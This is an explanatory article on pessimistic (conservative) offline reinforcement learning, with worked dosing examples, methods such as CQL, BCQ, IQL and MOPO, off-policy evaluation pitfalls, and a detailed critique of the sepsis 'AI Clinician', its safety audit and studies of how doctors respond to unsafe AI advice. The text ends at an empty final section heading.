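# Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, robotics and recommender systems

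## Why learning from records goes wrong, and what pessimism does about it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes, with no new trials during training. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and adjusts its rule. This works in a video game, but in an intensive care unit it would mean experimenting on patients with a half-trained program, and on a physical robot it is slow and expensive. Learning from records alone is attractive because hospitals, robotics laboratories and online services already hold large records of what their clinicians, operators and earlier software did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020),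 a tutorial, gives health care, dialogue and robot manipulation as example uses.

The records hold outcomes only for decisions that somebody made. A policy that repeats those decisions will do about as well as the people who made them, but departing from them means relying on answers to what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, and those answers may be badly wrong. Pessimistic methods, which many papers call conservative, therefore give a low value to actions that the records hardly cover, or rule them out. Researchers have tried these methods on sepsis treatment, diabetes drugs, robot arms and recommender systems.

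### One dosing decision

Suppose a doctor must give a patient a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The *state* is what the doctor knows about the patient at that moment, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here the patient's recovery on a scale from 0 to 1. A *policy* assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the actions in the records, in this case the prescribing habits of the hospital's doctors.

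Suppose the records cover 492 patients in similar condition. Doctors gave 400 of them the low dose, and they averaged a score of 0.70. Another 90 received the medium dose and averaged 0.74. Two received the high dose, and both scored 1.00. Suppose also that the doctors did not reserve any dose for healthier patients. In practice they often do, and having more cases does not correct for that.

Treatment usually involves many decisions, so each action should be judged by the sum of all later rewards. A *Q-value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Q-values are usually learned with the Bellman update, which relies on the fact that the value of an action now equals the reward now plus the value of the best action at the next step.

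$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the recorded next state. The maximum runs over every action $a'$ available in $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Training moves the Q-value towards the right-hand side, called the target. Repeating the update over all the records passes information about final outcomes back to earlier decisions. In deep Q-learning, a neural network holds the Q-values and returns one for every action in every state, even if no patient in that state ever received that action.

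### How a maximum picks out errors

The high dose has the highest raw average, but that average comes from only two patients. Suppose the high dose actually brings full recovery to 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Its true value, 0.60, is then the worst of the three, yet there is a 0.36 probability that both patients recover. If the doctors had five such rarely used options instead of one, each with two patients and the same true value, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about 89%. Each average is unbiased on its own, but the largest is biased upward because it tends to belong to whichever option had the luckiest patients.

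Neural networks add another source of error because they also estimate values for actions that no patient in the records received. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They note that the error is not necessarily biased upwards, but that taking the maximum over the estimated values leads to persistent overestimation of the Q-values.

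The Bellman update then passes this error back to earlier actions. Suppose a low dose on Monday, which is well documented in the records, leads to the state described above on Tuesday, with no reward in between. The target for Monday's low dose becomes $\gamma \times 1.00$. The 1.00 is a false value from a treatment that hardly any patient received on Tuesday, and almost every patient in that state belongs to a group that averaged 0.70 or 0.74.

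If the program could run new trials, it would prescribe the high dose, get worse results than it predicted and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even be useful in that setting, because it leads the program to collect data where data are scarce. Offline, the program never gets this correction, however long it trains.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard method that trains a policy network against a Q-network. In one test, two copies of DDPG learned at the same time from identical records, but only one chose the recorded actions. The other did much worse in every run. In another test, the records came from an expert. The offline learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others with higher estimated values, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The expert's data did not prevent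 this because the false values belonged to actions the expert never took.

Medical studies have mostly used a method without this kind of defence. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports that work on treatment policies had relied almost exclusively on the double deep Q-network (DDQN) and its variants. DDQN uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, which reduces the overestimation caused by using the same noisy estimates for both. But it has no term for how often an action occurs in the records. In the dosing example, both networks would learn the value of the high dose from the same two patients.

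Behaviour cloning avoids estimating values by using supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions, without regard to reward. In the example, it gives the low dose 81% of the time, as the doctors did, and reproduces their mistakes along with their skill. It can also make mistakes that the doctors did not. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that even when every recorded action is the best one, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions, because one mistake can take the policy into states that the records do not cover, where it makes more. The growth would be only linear if the learner could collect correct actions in the states it reaches itself. Offline methods that try to improve on the doctors also face this drift.

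### Subtracting for thin data

The simplest pessimistic rule takes each action's average outcome and subtracts an amount that depends on the number of cases $n$:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The rule uses a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The constant $c$ sets how pessimistic the rule is.

| Dose | Cases | Mean outcome | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 0.5 | Score, c = 1 |
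|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.675 | **0.650** |
| Medium | 90 | 0.74 | 0.740 | **0.687** | 0.635 |
| High | 2 | 1.00 | **1.000** | 0.646 | 0.293 |

Without pessimism, the high dose scores highest. With $c = 0.5$ the medium dose scores highest, at 0.687, and with $c = 1$ the low dose does, at 0.65. The medium dose stays ahead for any $c$ between about 0.43 and 0.72. Above that range, the rule picks the low dose, which is mostly what the doctors gave already. That choice means forgoing a possible gain of 0.04 supported by data from 90 patients. The records can't settle the right value of $c$, which depends on how much improvement the builder is willing to forgo for protection against error. The same trade-off arises with the lower bounds that recommender systems place on click rates.

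### Conservative Q-learning

Counting works only where cases repeat. Nambiar and colleagues describe each visit by a diabetes patient with 55 variables, so hardly any two visits share a state, and a neural network has to do the generalising. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the pessimism into the training of that network. It looks for the Q-function that minimises

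$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{Bellman target}\big)^2\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of records and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The squared term at the end is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which is small when the Q-values are close to their Bellman targets. The first term averages the Q-values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that concentrates on actions with high current Q-values. In the version that Kumar and colleagues test most, an action's probability under $\mu$ is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, so the actions with the highest Q-values get the most weight, and minimising the term lowers those values. The middle term has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises the Q-values of actions in the records. The number $\alpha$ sets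 the strength of the first two terms.

If a plain table could hold all the Q-values, one could set the derivative of this expression to zero and solve it exactly. Writing $\beta(a|s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, the solution is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\text{Bellman target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The Bellman target falls by $\alpha$ times a number that depends on how much more often $\mu$ picks the action than the doctors did. In the dosing example, the target is the average outcome because no further decision follows. For simplicity, suppose $\mu$ gives each dose a probability of one third. The number in brackets is then 81 for the high dose, 0.82 for the medium dose and −0.59 for the low dose. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the high dose falls from 1.00 to 0.19 and the medium dose from 0.74 to 0.732, while the low dose rises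 from 0.70 to 0.706. The medium dose now has the highest value, but if $\alpha$ is above about 0.028, the low dose does.

CQL's correction depends on the proportion of patients given each dose, whereas $c/\sqrt{n}$ depends on the number. Ten times as many patients in the same proportions would leave the correction unchanged, although 20 patients on the high dose are much better evidence than two. The $\alpha$ that the theoretical guarantee requires shrinks as records accumulate, but the builder has to reduce it. CQL also raises the value of common actions, such as the low dose here, above what the records support, so its estimates are not cautious for every action.

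What Kumar and colleagues prove concerns the policy as a whole. Set $\mu$ equal to the learned policy $\pi$ and average the correction over the policy's own choices. The result is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

which is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi$ copies the behaviour policy. For a policy that always gives the low dose it is 0.23, for always-medium 4.47 and for always-high 245. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The proof covers tables, linear models and some neural networks, and leaves deep networks in general open. An equivalent description is perhaps easier to keep in mind: CQL maximises the return that the records suggest, minus a charge for departing from whoever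 made the records.

The bound held up well in simulation. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with true values on Hopper records from a half-trained policy. Taking the lowest estimate from two Q-networks, a common precaution, overestimated the true value by about 26 trillion, and taking the lowest from twenty overestimated it by 885,000. CQL underestimated it by 7.5. A simpler variant without the middle term underestimated it by 157, which is why CQL includes that term. CQL also learned better policies, most clearly from records that mixed good and bad behaviour. On Hopper data that combined random and expert runs, it scored 110.5, where an expert scores 100, and no earlier method in the comparison scored above 11.1. Its advantage over plain imitation was less consistent. On one of the pen-handling datasets for a simulated robot hand, behaviour cloning scored 56.9 and the two CQL variants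 scored about 40. Some builders of robot arms have since changed the penalty.

The guarantee bounds the policy's value, not the harm it does. If the recovery score leaves out kidney damage, a policy can have a valid lower bound on recovery and still cause any amount of kidney damage. Even if the score counts every injury, the theorem bounds only its average, and a policy can have a high average while it injures a few patients badly. Kumar and colleagues call one of their results "safe" in a technical sense, meaning that the new policy's expected return falls below that of the behaviour policy by no more than a stated margin. A policy can meet this condition while copying a dangerous habit from the doctors.

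### Restricting actions, staying in the sample, penalising a model

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) forbids actions that are unlikely in the records, whereas CQL penalises them. In the original version, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model to propose actions like those in the records, adjusted each proposal within a small range, and took the one with the highest Q-value. For problems with a short list of actions, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reduced this to a threshold. They divide each action's probability in the records by that of the most common action and drop the action if the ratio is below the threshold. In the dosing example the ratio is 0.225 for the medium dose and 0.005 for the high dose, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves the low and medium doses and the policy picks medium, while a threshold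 of 0.3 leaves only low. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. On Atari games this version matched or beat the policy that had produced the records, once they removed that policy's random exploratory moves. The other methods they tested did worse, though they concede that matching the old policy is often not enough. BCQ has also been proved never to do worse than the behaviour policy, but the proof assumes a deterministic world, in which a single record of an action is enough to reveal its result, and patients don't respond that predictably.

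Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never computes the value of an unrecorded action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average over the recorded actions. Errors above the estimate get weight $\tau$ and errors below it get weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the plain mean, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the best recorded action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between the best observed actions and the noise in a finite sample. For the 492 patients the mean is 0.709, the expectile at 0.7 is 0.716, and at 0.99 it is 0.79, higher than the average of any dose except the one with two patients. IQL therefore removes the errors that come from actions nobody took, but an action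 that a few lucky patients received is still in the sample, and a high $\tau$ pulls the estimate toward its value. IQL partly addresses this by taking the expectile over actions only and using an ordinary mean over the different outcomes of the same action, but a mean of two outcomes is still noisy. The effect on the policy is softer because the policy is learned by imitating the recorded actions, with extra weight on those whose value exceeds the expectile. With a moderate weighting (an inverse temperature of 3), the high dose in the example goes from 0.4% of prescriptions to about 1%.

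Model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO) lets the policy leave the records but penalises it where the model is likely to be wrong. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) first train a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train the policy inside that model, on a reward of $r - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. In practice, $u$ is the largest spread that any of several trained models predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. From records of a simulated cheetah running, MOPO learned to jump while running and scored 4,017 on the new task, against 1,809 for the best recorded episode. But it can also fail to match expert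 performance present in the data, and *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that it often does. On Hopper data that was half expert, MOPO scored 23.7 and imitation 111.9. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that such penalties follow the model's error more closely than the distance from the data, and can be small far away from any record. That is a strength where the model is accurate that far out, but for a patient unlike anyone in the records, nobody can check whether it is. Robotics researchers still use the idea, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of it to real robots.

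### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Developers who cannot test a policy during training often cannot test it afterwards either. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a new policy would do, and the medical studies rely on it heavily.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) reweights the recorded patients by how likely the new policy was to act as the doctors did. For each patient one takes the new policy's probability of the recorded action, divides it by the doctors' probability, and multiplies these ratios over all of that patient's decisions. The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes:

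$$\text{WIS}=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward of patient $i$. Take two patients with one decision each. Anna received the medium dose, which the doctors give with probability 0.18, and recovered fully, so her outcome is 1. Ben received the low dose, which they give with probability 0.8, and did not recover, so his outcome is 0. A new policy gives the medium dose with probability 0.9 and the low dose with probability 0.08. Anna's weight is 0.9/0.18 = 5 and Ben's is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. The WIS estimate is 5/5.1, or 0.98.

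Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of possible recovery scores. Without it, the estimate would be the plain average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5, an impossible score. Levine and colleagues note that the division introduces some bias but greatly reduces variance. Even so, the 0.98 comes almost entirely from Anna. Long treatments make this worse because the ratios multiply. A patient with 18 decisions and a ratio of 1.5 at each has a weight of nearly 1,500, so a handful of patients can determine the result for thousands. The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. Nambiar and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression. They also softened the learned policy by giving a small probability to every action it would not choose. Otherwise, a policy that always picks a single action would give zero weight to every patient whose doctor even once did something else.

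Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a second value model for the finished policy. It repeats the Bellman update on the records but replaces the maximum with the policy's own choice, so the target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$. This removes the step that selects errors. If the policy prefers an action that the records lack, however, FQE's value for that action is still an extrapolation.

Concordance is the share of recorded decisions in which the policy picks what the human picked. It is easy to compute but doesn't measure outcomes. In the dosing example, a policy that always gives the high dose has a concordance of 0.4%, yet both WIS and a simple FQE would estimate its value at 1.00, based on the same two patients who misled Q-learning. Always giving the low dose has a concordance of 81% and a value of 0.70. A builder who sees only the estimated value would have no reason to distrust the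 1.00, but seeing the concordance beside it would provide one.

### Rare actions and unsafe actions

All of these methods consider whether an action has support, meaning that the records contain it often enough, in similar states, to estimate its effect. Support is separate from safety. An action is unsafe if it breaks a stated clinical, physical or user-protection rule, however often it occurs.

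A rare action isn't necessarily unsafe. The 13 options in the diabetes records of Nambiar and colleagues are all ordinary, such as raising a dose or starting a particular class of drug. Yet the rarest accounts for 0.01% of about 1.3 million visits, and CQL penalizes such rare options most heavily, even though one of them may be the best treatment for some patients.

A common action can also be a poor or unsafe one. The most common entry in the same records is "no change", which doctors chose in 51.2% of the visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above the target of 7%. Some of those decisions were surely right, but Nambiar and colleagues suspect that many reflect short consultations or a lack of specialist expertise. A method that favours common actions will favour "no change" too. Starting metformin is a routine step in diabetes care, but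 their guideline rules forbid it for patients whose kidney filtration rate is below 30. A network that generalises from the many patients with healthy kidneys can give metformin a high and apparently well-supported value for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

Nambiar and colleagues therefore enforce the rules in a separate step, where the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value among those the guidelines permit for that patient. This works only for written rules, and only when the state includes the measurement each rule needs.

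## Sepsis: the AI Clinician and the audit of its unsafe doses

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional routine, which is to give fluids until they stop helping, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, and start a vasopressor if the mean arterial pressure is still not above 65 mmHg. Excess fluid builds up and can damage organs, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. After decades of research, doctors still disagree about the right balance and treat similar patients very differently. This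 disagreement is useful for offline reinforcement learning because the records contain several different doses for the same kind of patient.

Most of the sickest sepsis patients receive aggressive treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied a standard learning algorithm to sepsis records and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. Many of them had died despite aggressive treatment, so the algorithm assigned low values to the treatments in the records. It assigned a higher value to leaving such patients untreated, although the records contained no comparable patients who had gone without treatment.

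### How the AI Clinician works

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressor every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided them into four-hour steps, with 48 variables per step. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar patients, which serve as the states. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is no drug, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The only reward came at the end of the record, and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100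 if the patient died.

With only 750 states, the method needs no neural network. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients in each state, on a given dose, moved to each of the other states, and turned the counts into probabilities. They started from a random policy, computed the value of every action under it, switched each state to its best action, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. The discount factor was 0.99, so late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones.

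The AI Clinician's pessimism comes from excluding rare transitions. Its developers dropped every transition that occurred fewer than five times, reasoning that a bad policy could harm patients, and the program could choose only among the remaining options. This is a hard cut-off, unlike the $c/\sqrt{n}$ penalty, which shrinks gradually as the count $n$ grows. The cut-off is also low. The training set had 13,666 patients with about 14 steps each, or roughly 260 decisions per cluster, so a dose could remain available even if doctors had chosen it in only about 2% of those decisions. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen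 it 5% of the time or less.

The rule may also have worked against its purpose by making some doses look safer than they were. A transition is a dose followed by a particular next state, so the threshold applies to outcomes as well as to doses. If 60 patients in a cluster received some dose and four of them died in the next step, the rule, taken literally, would delete those four deaths.

### An estimate that implies almost no deaths

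Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the program, each from a different clustering and a different random 80% of the patients. They scored each version on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling (WIS) and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Ranking by a lower bound is a second form of pessimism, applied to whole policies. But picking the best of 500 still risks choosing a version that scored well by chance, and the versions may have differed a lot. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a clustering with 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

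The chosen version therefore needed a test on other patients. The developers used 79,073 admissions from a second database, eRI, which covers many hospitals across the United States. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues give a formula that converts such values into approximate death rates:

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\big(100(1-m)-100m\big)$$

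Here $m$ is the share of patients who die and $T$ the average number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the 14.4 steps that the 2019 reply gives for the original data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or 6% if the patients behind that estimate had stays of only four steps. Both figures are hard to believe, because the AI Clinician only adjusts the doses of two existing treatments, and Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

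The most likely explanation is that a small and unusual group of patients determines the estimate. For scoring, the developers softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. Each time a doctor departed from the recommendation, that patient's weight therefore became about 2,400 times smaller than if the doctor had followed it, before dividing by the probability that doctors would choose each action. Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect for a similar policy without softening. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight, and they stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group.

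Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a symptom of this problem in the original results: in most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that this score means little, because WIS discards everyone who received a drug and keeps the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician is different because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This fairly answers the charge that the program had merely learned to do nothing, but it does not answer the wider objection, because the program's score still comes from whichever patients happened to receive the treatment it advised.

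### Mortality and the dose gap

The developers' second piece of evidence did not use importance weights. For each patient in the eRI data, they averaged the difference between the given and recommended doses, then plotted mortality against this average. Mortality was lowest where the average was close to zero and rose on both sides, as one would expect if the recommended doses were best.

The same curve can appear when the recommendations are bad. Suppose that mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 10% of them die, while severely ill patients receive a high dose and 40% die. If a rule never recommends vasopressors, mortality is 10% among patients whose treatment matched the rule and 40% among those who received far more than it recommended. Withholding the drug from everyone would then appear to lower mortality, even if the drug saves many of the severely ill.

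Gottesman and colleagues ran this check on real sepsis records, drawing the curves for a learned policy, a policy of no treatment and a policy that chose doses at random. All three showed the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. This is partly because the non-zero doses are grouped into quartiles. Most doses are small, so three of the four non-zero levels sit close to zero on the plot, and almost any policy resembles no treatment unless it recommends the top level. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, co-authored this warning, which was published a few months before their own paper used the method.

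The developers concede in their reply that averaging over a patient's stay adds another flaw. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as having received the recommended treatment. The dose-gap curve is therefore very weak evidence that following the advice would have saved lives.

In eRI, doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time. But patients there received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so a baseline rule of never giving them would have matched the doctors 83% of the time.

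### Low blood pressure left untreated

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method to see what it would recommend for individual patients, using one-hour steps and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both drugs. In the case they present, the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch, and their version recommended no treatment. They blame the reward, which counts only survival and gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. They also point to the original's four-hour steps. If a patient's pressure collapses and then recovers on a vasopressor within the same four hours, the record can show a normal pressure next to a vasopressor dose. A program could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

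Komorowski and colleagues reply that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one case proves nothing. The real doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests an unusual patient. They defend the reward by citing treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output but worsened survival. They accept that four hours is coarse, that the program "could have learnt some incorrect decisions", and that it was not ready for clinical use. They are right about the single case, but three years later some of the same developers counted how often the AI Clinician itself left low blood pressure untreated.

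### Four hazards, counted

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature. Each pairs a patient's condition with a dose that is clearly too low or too high for it. Two of the hazards use central venous pressure, a rough indicator of how full the circulation is. The study then checks 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III for these hazards.

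| Patient's condition | Unsafe dose | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
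| Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid level, above 240 mL/hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

A decision can meet more than one definition of unsafe. Counting each decision once, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, or 2.2% of all decision points. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 for the same patients, about 6% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice, a size chosen by trial and error. The count fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the clinicians' but only 6% below the original program's. Across a range of blood pressure thresholds, the original program did better than clinicians on three of the hazards. For patients with both low arterial and low venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant.

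The 2.2% figure understates the problem, because most decision points involve none of the four conditions and could not have counted as unsafe. When arterial pressure was below 55, clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of cases. An action can therefore be well supported by the data and still be unsafe. Leaving these patients untreated was so common that a rule against rare doses would not prevent it.

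Many of these clinicians may have had good reasons for withholding treatment. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients with low pressure tended to be less ill in other respects, and they suspect that some were receiving end-of-life care despite attempts to exclude such cases. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need an unusually high blood pressure. A doctor's reason cannot justify the program's choice if it is missing from the data, and the program may have learned to copy the doctor's exception for patients to whom it does not apply. Equal numbers of unsafe decisions would therefore not show that the program was as safe as the clinicians, and a 6% difference is small compared with this uncertainty. The significance tests also treat decisions as independent. If the cohort was about the size of the original one, each patient contributed nearly 60 decision points, and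 a single patient left untreated overnight could account for many of them.

The audit also does not show what would happen if the program directed treatment. It compares choices only in situations that the doctors' treatment had produced. A policy that gave less fluid from the start would put patients in different conditions, where it could make different errors.

The 18,929 unsafe choices may have remained partly because the penalty was too small. On the original scale, survival and death are 200 points apart, so 30 points equal a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The program still chooses an unsafe dose when it estimates a larger advantage than that, which can easily happen when data are thin. The clusters probably contribute as well, because the original program gives the same dose to everyone in a cluster, and one cluster can include patients with pressures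 above and below 55. A filter that checks the actual measurement before issuing a recommendation, like the guideline rules of Nambiar and colleagues for diabetes, would bring these four counts to zero. It would not prevent hazards that the data can't show, such as Habli and colleagues' example of fluid that a patient loses in ways no device records. The program might also recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor in the room can see already has too much.

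Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They estimate a value of 90 for the retrained policy and 99.5 for the original, against 0 for the clinicians. Those numbers do not fit the reward scale. If it still ran from −100 to +100, a value of 0 would mean that half the patients died, whereas the 90-day mortality in the 2018 data was 18.9%. A value of 99.5 would require practically everyone to survive and, at the original discount factor, to do so almost at once. Perhaps they shifted the scale to put clinicians at zero, but then a policy 99.5 points above the clinicians' true value would exceed the maximum possible score. The lower and upper quartiles of the 2,000 resampled estimates for the original policy were also both 99.5, as one would expect if nearly all the weight fell on a few survivors with short records. Without a reliable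 value estimate, the claim that the penalty did not substantially reduce performance is unsupported. The hazard counts do not depend on that estimate.

### Whether doctors catch unsafe advice

The developers intend the program to advise doctors, who would make the final decision. How much this protects patients depends on how doctors respond to the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked them to prescribe fluids and vasopressors. Each case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the variables that most influenced it. The AI advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL/hour and vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 µg/kg/min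 compared with no advice. Adding the explanation made no real difference, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow them more closely. The experiment showed that doctors did not simply ignore the advice, but it did not test whether the shifts were improvements.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to unsafe AI advice. The researchers placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor prescribed doses, read the AI recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had written all 228 recommendations themselves and made 76 of them unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. At the end of each case, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended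 dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's summary also includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. About six of the 76 unsafe recommendations were neither stopped nor escalated. Doctors looked at the unsafe recommendations more often than the safe ones, but they did not go back to the monitor or the chart to find out what was wrong. When the nurse gave scripted arguments for the unsafe dose, doctors changed their prescription 5% of the time.

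The doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If these rates held in practice and 2% of the advice were unsafe, as in the audit, doctors reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. They would miss three unsafe doses, and about 94% of their interventions would be against safe advice. Doctors could well catch fewer errors in real conditions, because those in the simulation had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and faced errors that the researchers had deliberately made extreme.

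*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 experiment with advice that was wrong in more ordinary ways. The advice came from a different model, which ranks 12 treatment plans by the death rate among similar past patients. By WIS, its recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions across all 6,928 patients, but not in several groups of complex cases. In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians each received up to six complex cases, for which a panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Always following the model's top recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice.

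The physicians did much better than the advice they received, though their lead over unaided colleagues was not statistically significant. They often corrected a poor recommendation by moving one step away from it on the dose grid. But seeing a plan also made them about 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the plan was poor. This kind of oversight reduces but does not eliminate the harm from bad advice, and extreme doses are probably the easiest errors to catch.

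### At the bedside

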